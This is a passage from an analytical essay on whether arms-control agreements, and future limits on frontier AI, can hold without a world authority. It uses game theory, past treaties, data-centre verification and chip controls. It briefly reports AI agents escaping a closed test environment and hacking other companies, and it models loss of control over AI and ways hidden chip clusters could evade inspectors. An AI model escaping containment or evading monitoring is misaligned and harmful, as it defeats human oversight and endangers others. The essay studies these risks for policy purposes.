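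B now has to decide whether to join A in putting pressure on C. It may sincerely think the evidence is too weak. It may also depend on trade with C, fear A more than C, or hope that A will pressure C without its help. No rule of the concert obliges B to act, and C can offer it something valuable in return for staying neutral.

The earlier condition for when cheating is worthwhile shows how much this matters. Suppose the others have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a cheat. If they punish 30 per cent of the cheats they detect, as they might under a bare treaty, cheating is worthwhile whenever the gain is more than about a third of the loss from punishment. If the habit of acting together raises that figure to 60 per cent, the gain has to be more than about nine-tenths of the loss. If an authority were certain to punish every cheat detected, the gain would have to be more than four times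 the loss. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a concert could deter much cheating and still fail when the gain is large.

If A and B act together, they can cut off trade with C or threaten to start their own programmes. Bombing C's laboratory would risk a nuclear war if C has nuclear weapons. The threat to copy C is useful only if C would be worse off once A and B had the technology too. If the technology is a weapon that mainly helps whoever has it first, C may expect to win before the others catch up. If it is a pathogen that could escape, two more laboratories would add to the danger.

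The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the three sponsors of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme in breach of it. In 1989 a senior scientist defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, partly to avoid weakening him. Soviet officials let experts visit four sites in 1991 but denied breaching the treaty. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme the next year, and the three governments agreed to inspect one another's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

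Quiet diplomacy got visitors into some of the laboratories. The treaty alone had failed to do this in seventeen years because it provided for no inspections. But the breakthrough came from a defector and a change of regime. The other two powers had no way to open the remaining sites, and they did not want to spoil their wider business with Moscow.

### What a concert adds to a treaty

The parties to a treaty on one technology can usually bargain only over that technology. The members of a concert deal with each other on many matters at once, so they can offer a suspected cheat a concession on another matter in return for opening a laboratory, or penalize it on another matter for refusing. They know one another's diplomats and can let a government back down without public disgrace. They can also impose a ban on states that never signed it, as the four powers imposed a limit on Mehemet Ali's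 army. The parties to a treaty among equals can do none of this unless the strongest of them already behave like a concert.

An authority above states could order C to open the laboratory and make B help pay for the consequences, but the members of a concert can only ask them to. Their wider dealings may even make them more lenient, because a quarrel over one laboratory could end their cooperation on everything else. A concert's ban on its own members therefore lasts only as long as each expects to do worse by breaking it.

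## Agreements that hold without an enforcer

The argument for a world authority depends on the premise that sovereign states cannot reliably bind themselves. Hobbes thought promises were worthless without force to back them. Fearon (1995) claimed more narrowly that in particular situations two states may be unable to promise credibly to keep a bargain, even though both prefer it to war. That leaves other situations in which they can. A self-enforcing agreement holds without an outside enforcer because each party would be worse off if it broke its word. A simple game shows when such an agreement is possible.

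### A choice that comes round every year

Suppose two states each decide every year whether to build a weapon or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 that year. If both build, they are in a race and each gets 1. If only one builds, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Played once, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Building is better whatever the other state does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of nothing), so both build and get 1, although both could have had 3.

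When states face the same choice every year, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose each holds back until the other cheats, then builds every year after that. Let *δ* be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year. If *δ* is 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90 per cent as much as the same benefit now, and a benefit the year after counts for 81 per cent. Impatience and the fear that the government or the agreement may not last both lower *δ*.

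A cheat gains 2 in the first year, because it gets 5 instead of 3, and loses 2 in every later year, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Seen from the first year, the later losses add up to

2*δ* + 2*δ*² + 2*δ*³ + … = 2*δ* / (1 − *δ*).

A government gains nothing by cheating if this sum is at least 2, which is true when *δ* is at least one half. Restraint therefore holds if governments give next year at least half as much weight as this year. Most governments probably give it more than that.

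But this assumes that the other state responds after a single year. If the cheating goes unseen for *k* years, the cheat gains 2 in each of those years before it starts to lose 2 a year. The gains are worth 2(1 − *δ*ᵏ) / (1 − *δ*) and the later losses 2*δ*ᵏ / (1 − *δ*). The losses are at least as large as the gains when

*δ*ᵏ ≥ 1/2.

| Years before the other state responds | Weight that next year must carry |
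|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 17 | 0.96 |

A leader who sees a 20 per cent chance of losing power each year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, has a *δ* of at most 0.8. The threat of a response after three years could deter that leader, but a four-year delay would be too long. The formula is a special case of a result in Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), which models good monitoring as a short delay between cheating and the response.

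These results assume that both states know the payoffs and that the payoffs never change. They also assume that the victim will carry out its threat to race forever, even though racing gives it 1 a year and it could forgive the cheat and go back to 3. Finally, they assume that the victim can still race on equal terms after years of being cheated.

### Cheating that wins for good

A decisive weapon would break that last assumption. Suppose now that a state that cheats without being stopped in time wins lasting dominance, worth 10 a year. If the other state catches it in time, the two are in a race worth 1 a year. Let *p* be the chance of catching the cheat in time, and ignore the small extra gain while the cheating is going on. Cheating is then worth, on average,

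*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 10 = 10 − 9*p*

a year, while restraint is worth 3. Restraint holds if 3 is at least 10 − 9*p*, so *p* must be at least 7/9, or about 78 per cent.

Patience doesn't make cheating easier to deter, because the prize lasts as long as the penalty and a patient government values both. (Counting the extra gain in the first year raises the threshold slightly, to about 80 per cent when *δ* is 0.9.) The size of the prize matters much more. If dominance were worth 100 a year, the chance of catching the cheat in time would have to be 98 per cent, close to what the Joint Chiefs demanded in 1946. A harsher response lowers the threshold. If discovery left the cheat with a loss of 10 a year instead of a race worth 1, a 35 per cent chance would be enough.

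The calculation assumes that a government bases its decision on average outcomes, and it leaves out fear. A state that expects its rival to cheat may build first to avoid being dominated. Fearon describes a similar problem in civil wars, where a faction that gains control of the state may be able to eliminate its opponents or permanently weaken them, in which case their threat to retaliate later does not deter it.

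### What an enforcer would add

An agreement can therefore hold without an enforcer, provided that the other parties discover cheating early, their response hurts the cheater, and the cheater can't gain anything irreversible before that response arrives.

A world government would also need to discover cheating early, and it would have to act before the cheater had won, as the case of the five hidden warheads showed. Its main advantage is a more reliable response.

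Suppose inspectors have an 85 per cent chance of discovering a cheat in time, and the other states have an 80 per cent chance of responding effectively. The chance of stopping the cheat is then 68 per cent, below the 78 per cent needed in the example. An authority that always responded effectively would raise it to 85 per cent, and restraint would hold. But if inspectors had only a 70 per cent chance of discovering the cheat in time, even a guaranteed response would not be enough. A world government's powers of search might improve the chance of discovery. Still, the case for a world government is strongest where states can detect cheating well but may not act on it. It would have much the same trouble as a treaty if detection were poor, and would add little if detection were good and the victims were able and willing to respond.

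### The Yale group's alternative to a world authority

Much of this reasoning already appears in the 1946 book by Brodie and colleagues. Frederick Dunn wrote in its introduction that if the danger comes from the prize for cheating, it is sensible to make that prize worthless. He thought atomic bombs could do this, because a cheat who attacked a country that could strike back would conquer only ruins.

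William Fox, who wrote the chapter on control, thought that any limit on atomic weapons "must be self-enforcing", meaning that it had to leave the great powers with no temptation to break it. He ruled out a world government for the time being, since neither Moscow nor Washington would accept one. But he thought states might limit their own freedom of action without giving a higher authority more freedom to act.

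Fox's plan had three stages. In the first, every country with atomic bombs would promise to retaliate at once against anyone who used one without the Security Council's permission. The promise would rest on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, so no great power could veto the response. The second stage would begin when other countries had learned to make bombs. Each country with bombs would then keep a small stock under close inspection. All the stocks together would be roughly enough to make the strongest state surrender, so no country's own stock would be nearly enough. With five equal stocks, for example, an attacker would have a fifth of the bombs and face the other four-fifths. The discovery of a violation would be the signal for everyone to rearm. In the third stage, states might abolish the bombs altogether, but Fox thought this would be possible only after long experience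 of inspection.

The small stocks were meant to stop a state that cheated from winning irreversibly, because a state that hid ten extra bombs would still face retaliation. This works for weapons that states can deter each other from using, but not for a pathogen that might escape from a laboratory.

Fox also saw a problem with relying on retaliation for long. Governments that knew their rivals feared war might keep pushing them, until one side found war less intolerable than the tension. The absence of gas attacks on Europe's battlefields in the Second World War did not reassure him much. He pointed out that gas had not been a decisive weapon, and that few people doubted Hitler would have used it if it could have saved him from defeat.

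### Hard bargains and easy treaties

States have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and Fearon shows that caring more about the future can make an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. In his model, two states first hold out for the terms each prefers and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under whatever terms they reach. States that care more about the future are more deterred by later punishment, but they also have more reason to hold out, because they put more weight on the future benefits of better terms. Once a standoff has begun, its expected length is inversely proportional to the rate at which the governments discount the future. If that rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent a year, the standoff lasts twice as long on average.

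Fearon thinks this partly explains the early Cold War arms race. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. He thought the race was costly, but he expected the Soviet Union to give way first.

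In 1963, the superpowers did agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Each could easily detect such a test and reply with one of its own, so Fearon calls the partial test ban straightforwardly self-enforcing. A ban on underground tests would have needed more inspectors on Soviet soil than Moscow would allow. Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that inspectors were bound to spy.

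This makes the general record of treaties hard to interpret. Some scholars have found that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement, and conclude that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare these scholars to a school official who decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras play no more wrong notes at concerts after rehearsals are cut. The orchestras may have switched to easier music, just as states may choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

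They define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it, and they argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishments. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. The threat of two periods of punishment can support a 5 per cent cut. But as the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

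This is bad news for a ban on a decisive weapon, which would be a very deep agreement, but it is not necessarily an argument for a world government. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement may be decentralised, with the parties punishing one another. They also accept that the missile and warhead cuts at the end of the Cold War look like deep agreements without provisions for enforcement. But they argue that nobody can tell how deep those agreements were, because the Soviet system whose behaviour would serve as the comparison no longer exists.

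### Inspection that reveals too much

States often refuse the better inspection that could catch cheats in time, even when they are not cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a trade-off. Inspectors have to see enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. If they need to see more than the state can safely show, no agreement is possible.

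Iraq is their clearest case. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Yet he kept obstructing inspectors, above all at his palaces and at the office that had hidden the weapons. That office also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown and had placed intelligence agents in earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear that inspections would put him in danger. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was still hiding something.

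The trade-off is much milder for things that are large and slow to build. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and its successor, the great powers limited their biggest warships without any inspections, because spies and reporters could see a battleship during the years it took to build. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain refused these, partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had.

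Downs and colleagues give a less favourable account of the naval treaty, in which all the main parties cheated. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons each, although the limit was 33,000. They add that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about those it noticed. The two accounts are largely compatible, because a ship a tenth over the limit was hard to detect and made little difference, while an extra battleship would have mattered more and was nearly impossible to hide. The limits suppressed competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. In 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving, which the treaty allowed, so inspections could not have saved the treaty.

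Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed all cheating and nothing else, some agreement would be possible however great the temptation to cheat. Cheating would be no better than racing openly, which a state could do without a treaty, and both sides could share the money they save by not racing. But the stronger side must be able to make an offer that the other would rather accept than race. Such an offer may be hard to find if the winner would gain lasting dominance, and the side that gives up the weapon would have to trust that the concessions would continue.

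### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lacked two of the three conditions. Without inspectors, early discovery depended on spies and luck. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. A defector exposed the Soviet weapons programme only in 1989, seventeen years after the signing. In the game above, the prospect of being discovered that late would deter a government from cheating only if it valued next year at least 96 per cent as much as this year.

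Even that overstates the deterrent, because Moscow had no arms race to fear. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, because he thought nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary. The United States did not resume production when it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the Americans had no good way to show that they weren't.

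The third condition did hold. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced weapons that could have killed enormous numbers, but it gave Moscow no lasting dominance, because the West could still answer an attack with nuclear weapons. The threat of retaliation limited what the Soviet Union could gain by cheating, but it did not protect against an accident. If the anthrax had been contagious, one leak might have started an epidemic that no Soviet leader intended.

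### Missiles and warheads

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did much better. By 1991 the two superpowers had destroyed 2,692 missiles, all those they had declared in the forbidden classes. According to Coe and Vaynman, the talks nearly failed over inspection. The United States first proposed to inspect any missile site at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The negotiators settled for permanent monitoring at one factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gates was a forbidden type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This monitoring would have missed some cheating, but a few hidden missiles would have mattered little.

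The factory monitoring ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a forbidden cruise missile in the late 2000s. They accused Russia publicly in 2014, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty itself. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned.

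That was the kind of retaliation the game requires, but it came about ten years after the alleged cheating began. The delay was tolerable because the new missile did not threaten to give Russia a decisive advantage. The United States also had a motive besides retaliation. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of this kind, and some American officials wanted to match them. An agreement between two states can therefore fail even if both keep it, because a third state may make restraint less valuable to one of them.

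New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections mattered because satellites can count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its role in the treaty's transparency system, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*. The United States responded by withholding its own data. Russia said it would still respect the limits, and American officials thought any excess was small.

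The limits outlasted the inspections by several years, during the worst period in relations since the Cold War. They probably held because neither side had much to gain from a few hundred extra warheads, since the other's submarines could still retaliate. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended again.

The treaty ended more because bargaining failed than because enforcement did. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic during six months of talks, but Lewis and Stein saw little agreement on what a new treaty should contain. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, and that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has continued to resist, according to Outlook India's *Can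 Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reported that by late September a Kremlin spokesman was saying talks should already have begun.

This looks like the standoff in Fearon's model, in which each government rejects an acceptable agreement because it hopes for a better one. A world government could impose limits on all three countries, but they would first have to agree on its constitution. They would be bargaining over control of an authority meant to be permanent, so each would have more reason to hold out for better terms than it has in talks on a treaty that will expire.

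## Whether limits on AI can bind great powers without a single authority

China has refused to join talks on limiting nuclear weapons, but in September 2026 it agreed with the United States to hold a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Neither government has accepted any limit on the AI it may build. If they ever agree on one, it can last without an enforcer only if, as with other arms agreements, cheating is discovered early, the response hurts the cheater, and the cheater cannot gain an irreversible advantage before that response.

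Developers train an AI model by running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, then run the finished model for users. The largest training runs occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for months. Developers also use finished models to help design their successors. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

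### What inspectors could detect

AI chips resemble the uranium of 1946 in that few places can supply them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Large data centres are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A hundred thousand of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can see the substations and cooling plant. Small clusters are harder to detect, because sixteen H100s need only about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

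*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and gates as highly feasible in under two years. Each side would check which chips went in and out, using the kinds of fences and cameras data centres already have. The survey cites START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, as a precedent.

Such monitoring tracks declared chips but does not show what they are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Thousands of chips training one large model must exchange data constantly, while chips answering users' questions need to exchange much less. The parties could therefore slow the links between chips so that they could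 still serve users but not easily train a large model. They could also restrict the precision of the chips' arithmetic to help separate AI from other kinds of computing.

These methods work less well for some newer kinds of AI development. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary use and can run in separate clusters. An AI system designing better AI looks like ordinary use too. Power readings are also hard to interpret at a site that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds. Chips that report their own work might solve these problems, but they are further from ready than cameras, because a government that owns a chip can take it apart and try to falsify its reports.

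More thorough inspection of a data centre also reveals more of what it holds, including the models themselves, customers' data and sometimes military work. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in other arms control. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Amodei calls this the key step in verifying promises to slow down. But the American government would be very unlikely to give Chinese officials the same access.

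Undeclared chips are a larger gap. The Institute's draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Countries would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s at a declared site. A cluster just under that size, running at 40 per cent of its top speed, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But if a country owned a million H100s and its inventory missed 1 per cent of them, those 10,000 chips could pass the limit in about three days. They would use 14 megawatts, no more than a large factory. In about ten months, they could perform a hundred times as many operations as the limit allows, which is near the scale of the leading models of 2025. The low limit gives inspectors some warning before a hidden project becomes dangerous, but only if they can count chips far more accurately than the United States has counted its plutonium.

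How early inspectors must discover a secret AI project depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose the project needs 12 months, the other side needs three months to respond, and inspectors have a 15 per cent chance of discovering the project each month. The chance that they discover it in time is then 1 − 0.85⁹, or 77 per cent. In the earlier example of a weapon that brings lasting dominance, restraint held if that chance was at least 78 per cent. If AI systems do enough of the research to finish the project in six months, the chance falls to 39 per cent. Doubling the monthly chance of discovery would raise it to 83 per cent if governments also agreed in advance to respond within a month. A rule against letting AI speed up its own development would therefore make the other rules easier to verify.

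### What falling costs change

A limit on computing power weakens as researchers learn to get the same results with less of it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

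That is the price of using a model, but the cost of training one has probably fallen more slowly. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so it falls nearly threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in between six and seven years. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, it would take less than three.

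If the cost of training a dangerous model fell from $1 billion to $1 million, the number of actors able to afford it would grow from a few states and companies to thousands of organisations. If three actors could train such a model, and each had a 2 per cent chance per year of doing so without being stopped, the chance that at least one would succeed in a given year would be about 6 per cent. With 300 such actors it would be 99.8 per cent, and inspectors would have to cut each actor's chance to about 1 in 5,000 to bring the total back to 6 per cent. A problem among a few states (Bostrom's Type 2a) would have become a problem of policing many actors (his Type 1). The American and Chinese governments could both keep their promises and still fail to stop a company in a third country.

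How much the spread of older AI models matters depends on whether the danger is relative or absolute. A country gains military dominance only by being ahead of its rivals, so it gains little from a cheap copy of last year's best model. But a model that can design a pathogen is just as dangerous a year later. The leading countries stay ahead as long as they keep advancing. If they stop at an agreed limit, others will eventually reach it, and whoever then crosses it will be ahead of the great powers.

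The draft treaty would therefore also ban research that makes forbidden models easier to build or harder to detect. This ban would slow the fall in costs, since much of that fall comes from the same research. But it would be harder to verify than a ban on large data centres, because a researcher can have a useful idea anywhere and test it on a few chips.

### Whether a lead could be decisive

In his September essay, Amodei said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He proposed stopping sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and closing loopholes such as renting computers abroad. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quotes his prediction that this would significantly widen America's lead over three to five years, "the window when AI becomes geopolitically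 most important". In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead and that they have a substantial advantage in computing power. Anthropic would gain from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, as its critics point out, but it could still be right about the danger.

The education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models turns into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also matter. Nuclear weapons strengthen his objection. A country with better AI would still have to find nearly all of its rival's submarines and mobile missiles at once before it could dictate terms without fear of retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025)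 that AI is unlikely to make this possible soon.

The value of a head start again depends on the speed of research. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace. That might be enough for a new kind of weapon, though building it would still take factories and time. I think a lead of a few months probably isn't decisive today, but nobody knows how long that will remain true, and governments may act on the fear that it no longer is.

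The other possibility is that nobody would gain from winning, because the winner would lose control of its AI. In the earlier game, restraint was worth 3 a year and cheating that nobody stopped was worth 10. Suppose a cheat also has a chance *u* of losing control, which counts as −100. Cheating without being stopped is then worth

10(1 − *u*) − 100*u* = 10 − 110*u*,

which is more than 3 only if *u* is below about 6 per cent. A government that thought the risk higher would hold back even if nobody were watching. It would still have to worry about a rival that thought the risk lower, since an AI that escaped from the rival's control could harm everyone.

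Recent accidents may have raised people's estimates of *u*. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company paused its training as a result. Governments have reacted less strongly so far.

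### Who would stop a great power

The main proposals for limiting AI differ most in what would happen if the United States or China refused to comply.

| Proposal | Order it assumes | Who would stop a great power | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage | Anarchy, with no agreement | Its rivals, each on its own account | Cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres |
| American-Chinese treaty | A treaty whose leading members act together like a concert | The other great power and its partners | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
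| Inspection agency | A treaty with an international inspectorate | Other governments, after the agency reports a breach | Whatever they can agree on |
| Single international project | A limited-purpose authority | Its member states, or the project itself if its AI is far enough ahead | Sanctions and force, or superior technology |
| Coordinated national laws | Sovereign states with similar rules | Nobody directly | Rivals can restrict its access to chips |

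*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that great powers can restrain each other without any agreement. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling training runs, then disrupt a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. Each state would expect this and hold back. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and argues that something like it already exists, because large data centres are so vulnerable to attack.

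The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025) question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under the sabotage plan, a government has to strike first, based on its beliefs about its rival's research. Those beliefs might be wrong, or the rival might think the government was using AI as an excuse to attack.

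Sabotage also usually delays a programme without ending it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme. Bombs destroy chips, but copies of a model can survive elsewhere, and a state that expects an attack can bury its data centres or spread them out. If each attack delayed a rival by six months and carried a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war, a ten-year delay would take 20 attacks, with a combined risk of 33 per cent. So the threat of sabotage may deter a state from openly racing for dominance, but it is a poor way to enforce a lasting limit.

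The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty would set thresholds in advance and send inspectors, giving governments better grounds for accusing one another. The United States and China would lead the coalition. If a state seemed to be developing superintelligence, members would normally begin with measures like trade restrictions, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. These provisions would also apply to countries that never joined.

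The United States and China could probably enforce the treaty against a small country, much as the Concert of Europe limited Mehemet Ali's army. But if either of them broke it, the other would have to enforce it, and the treaty would make an attack for that purpose lawful among its members but no less dangerous. The treaty's real gains are mainly better detection and clearer rules, and it still depends on the same final threat that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on.

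An inspection agency would have less power than a single world authority. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such an agency could tell the United States and China about each other's work, which may be the most useful thing an international body could do, but it could not force either country to stop.

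*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023), goes much further, proposing that only one international institution may develop advanced AI, while its members enforce a ban everywhere else. The plan resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 and has the same weakness, since the country hosting the data centres could seize them.

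The project might eventually have better AI than any state. It could then defend itself and perhaps stop a great power without help. At that point it would be a singleton even in the narrow sense, and whoever controlled it could rule the world. If the project stayed weak, it would depend on its members to enforce the ban, as the treaty does.

### National laws and chip controls

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*), so that the tools would be ready if a slowdown became necessary. They did not say who would enforce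 a slowdown, so the letter is compatible with almost any of the other proposals.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more specific about domestic law. He wants risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a limit on how quickly AI may improve AI, and rules to slow the most advanced work. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh's summary in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), the government could block training runs as well as releases, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next. Parekh adds that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's leaders published a similar call for limits on the same day as Amodei, but their essay gives government no role and includes no means of enforcement.

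A government can stop its own companies. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how American government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. Each company fears slowing down alone, but national law could bind them all, so solving this prisoner's dilemma doesn't require a world authority. But a government could still exempt its own military project or repeal the law.

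Amodei's proposal would also be hard to verify from abroad. He now prefers to block models that reach dangerous levels of ability without matching safeguards, rather than limit computing power. This rewards companies for making models safer. But inspectors would need to test a model to measure its abilities, whereas they can estimate computing power from chips and electricity. A foreign government would probably have to either trust the testers or get access to its rival's most valuable secrets.

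Amodei's approach to China combines an offer of coordination with a threat to its supply of chips. He supports three bills on chip controls, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One of them, the Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to report their location, which would also help inspectors verify a treaty. In written testimony to a Senate committee in December 2025, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said that access to chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could catch up.

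Chip controls are one of the few ways to hurt a great power without attacking it. But if the United States uses them all before any agreement, it has less left to threaten China with if China cheats, and China has less reason to sign. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's September plan. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will never agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both countries. This better fits the logic of a self-enforcing agreement, because China could avoid the penalty by holding back and would get American restraint in return.

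### Where the talks stand

At the White House in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. Like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, the channel could help them handle an accident, but a government that was cheating on AI limits would not use it to report itself.

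*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release. It notes that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

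AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This promise about conduct would be very difficult to verify, because an outsider who saw a missile launch could not tell whether an officer had made the decision or merely approved a machine's. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

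The United Nations has moved more slowly towards binding rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can give governments orders. A respected panel might still help governments agree on how large the danger is, which affects whether they want to cheat.

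### Whether a single authority is needed

The case for a single authority is strongest if AI becomes both cheap and decisive. Hundreds of actors could then gain or destroy a great deal before anyone responded. The threat of later punishment would do little to deter them, so someone would have to prevent every attempt. A treaty leaves prevention to governments, which could inspect every private data centre in their countries but exempt their own armies. An authority that controlled the chip factories, had the right to enter any site and was strong enough to shut it down would not need the offender's permission. It could also act at once, while two great powers might take crucial weeks to decide whether to risk a war.

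But such an authority would still have to find the sites. If a few hundred chips were enough, it would have to watch offices and perhaps homes worldwide, which would bring back the dangers of Bostrom's mass surveillance. To overpower the United States or China, it would probably also need better AI than either, which would give it the lead that the ban was supposed to deny to everyone.

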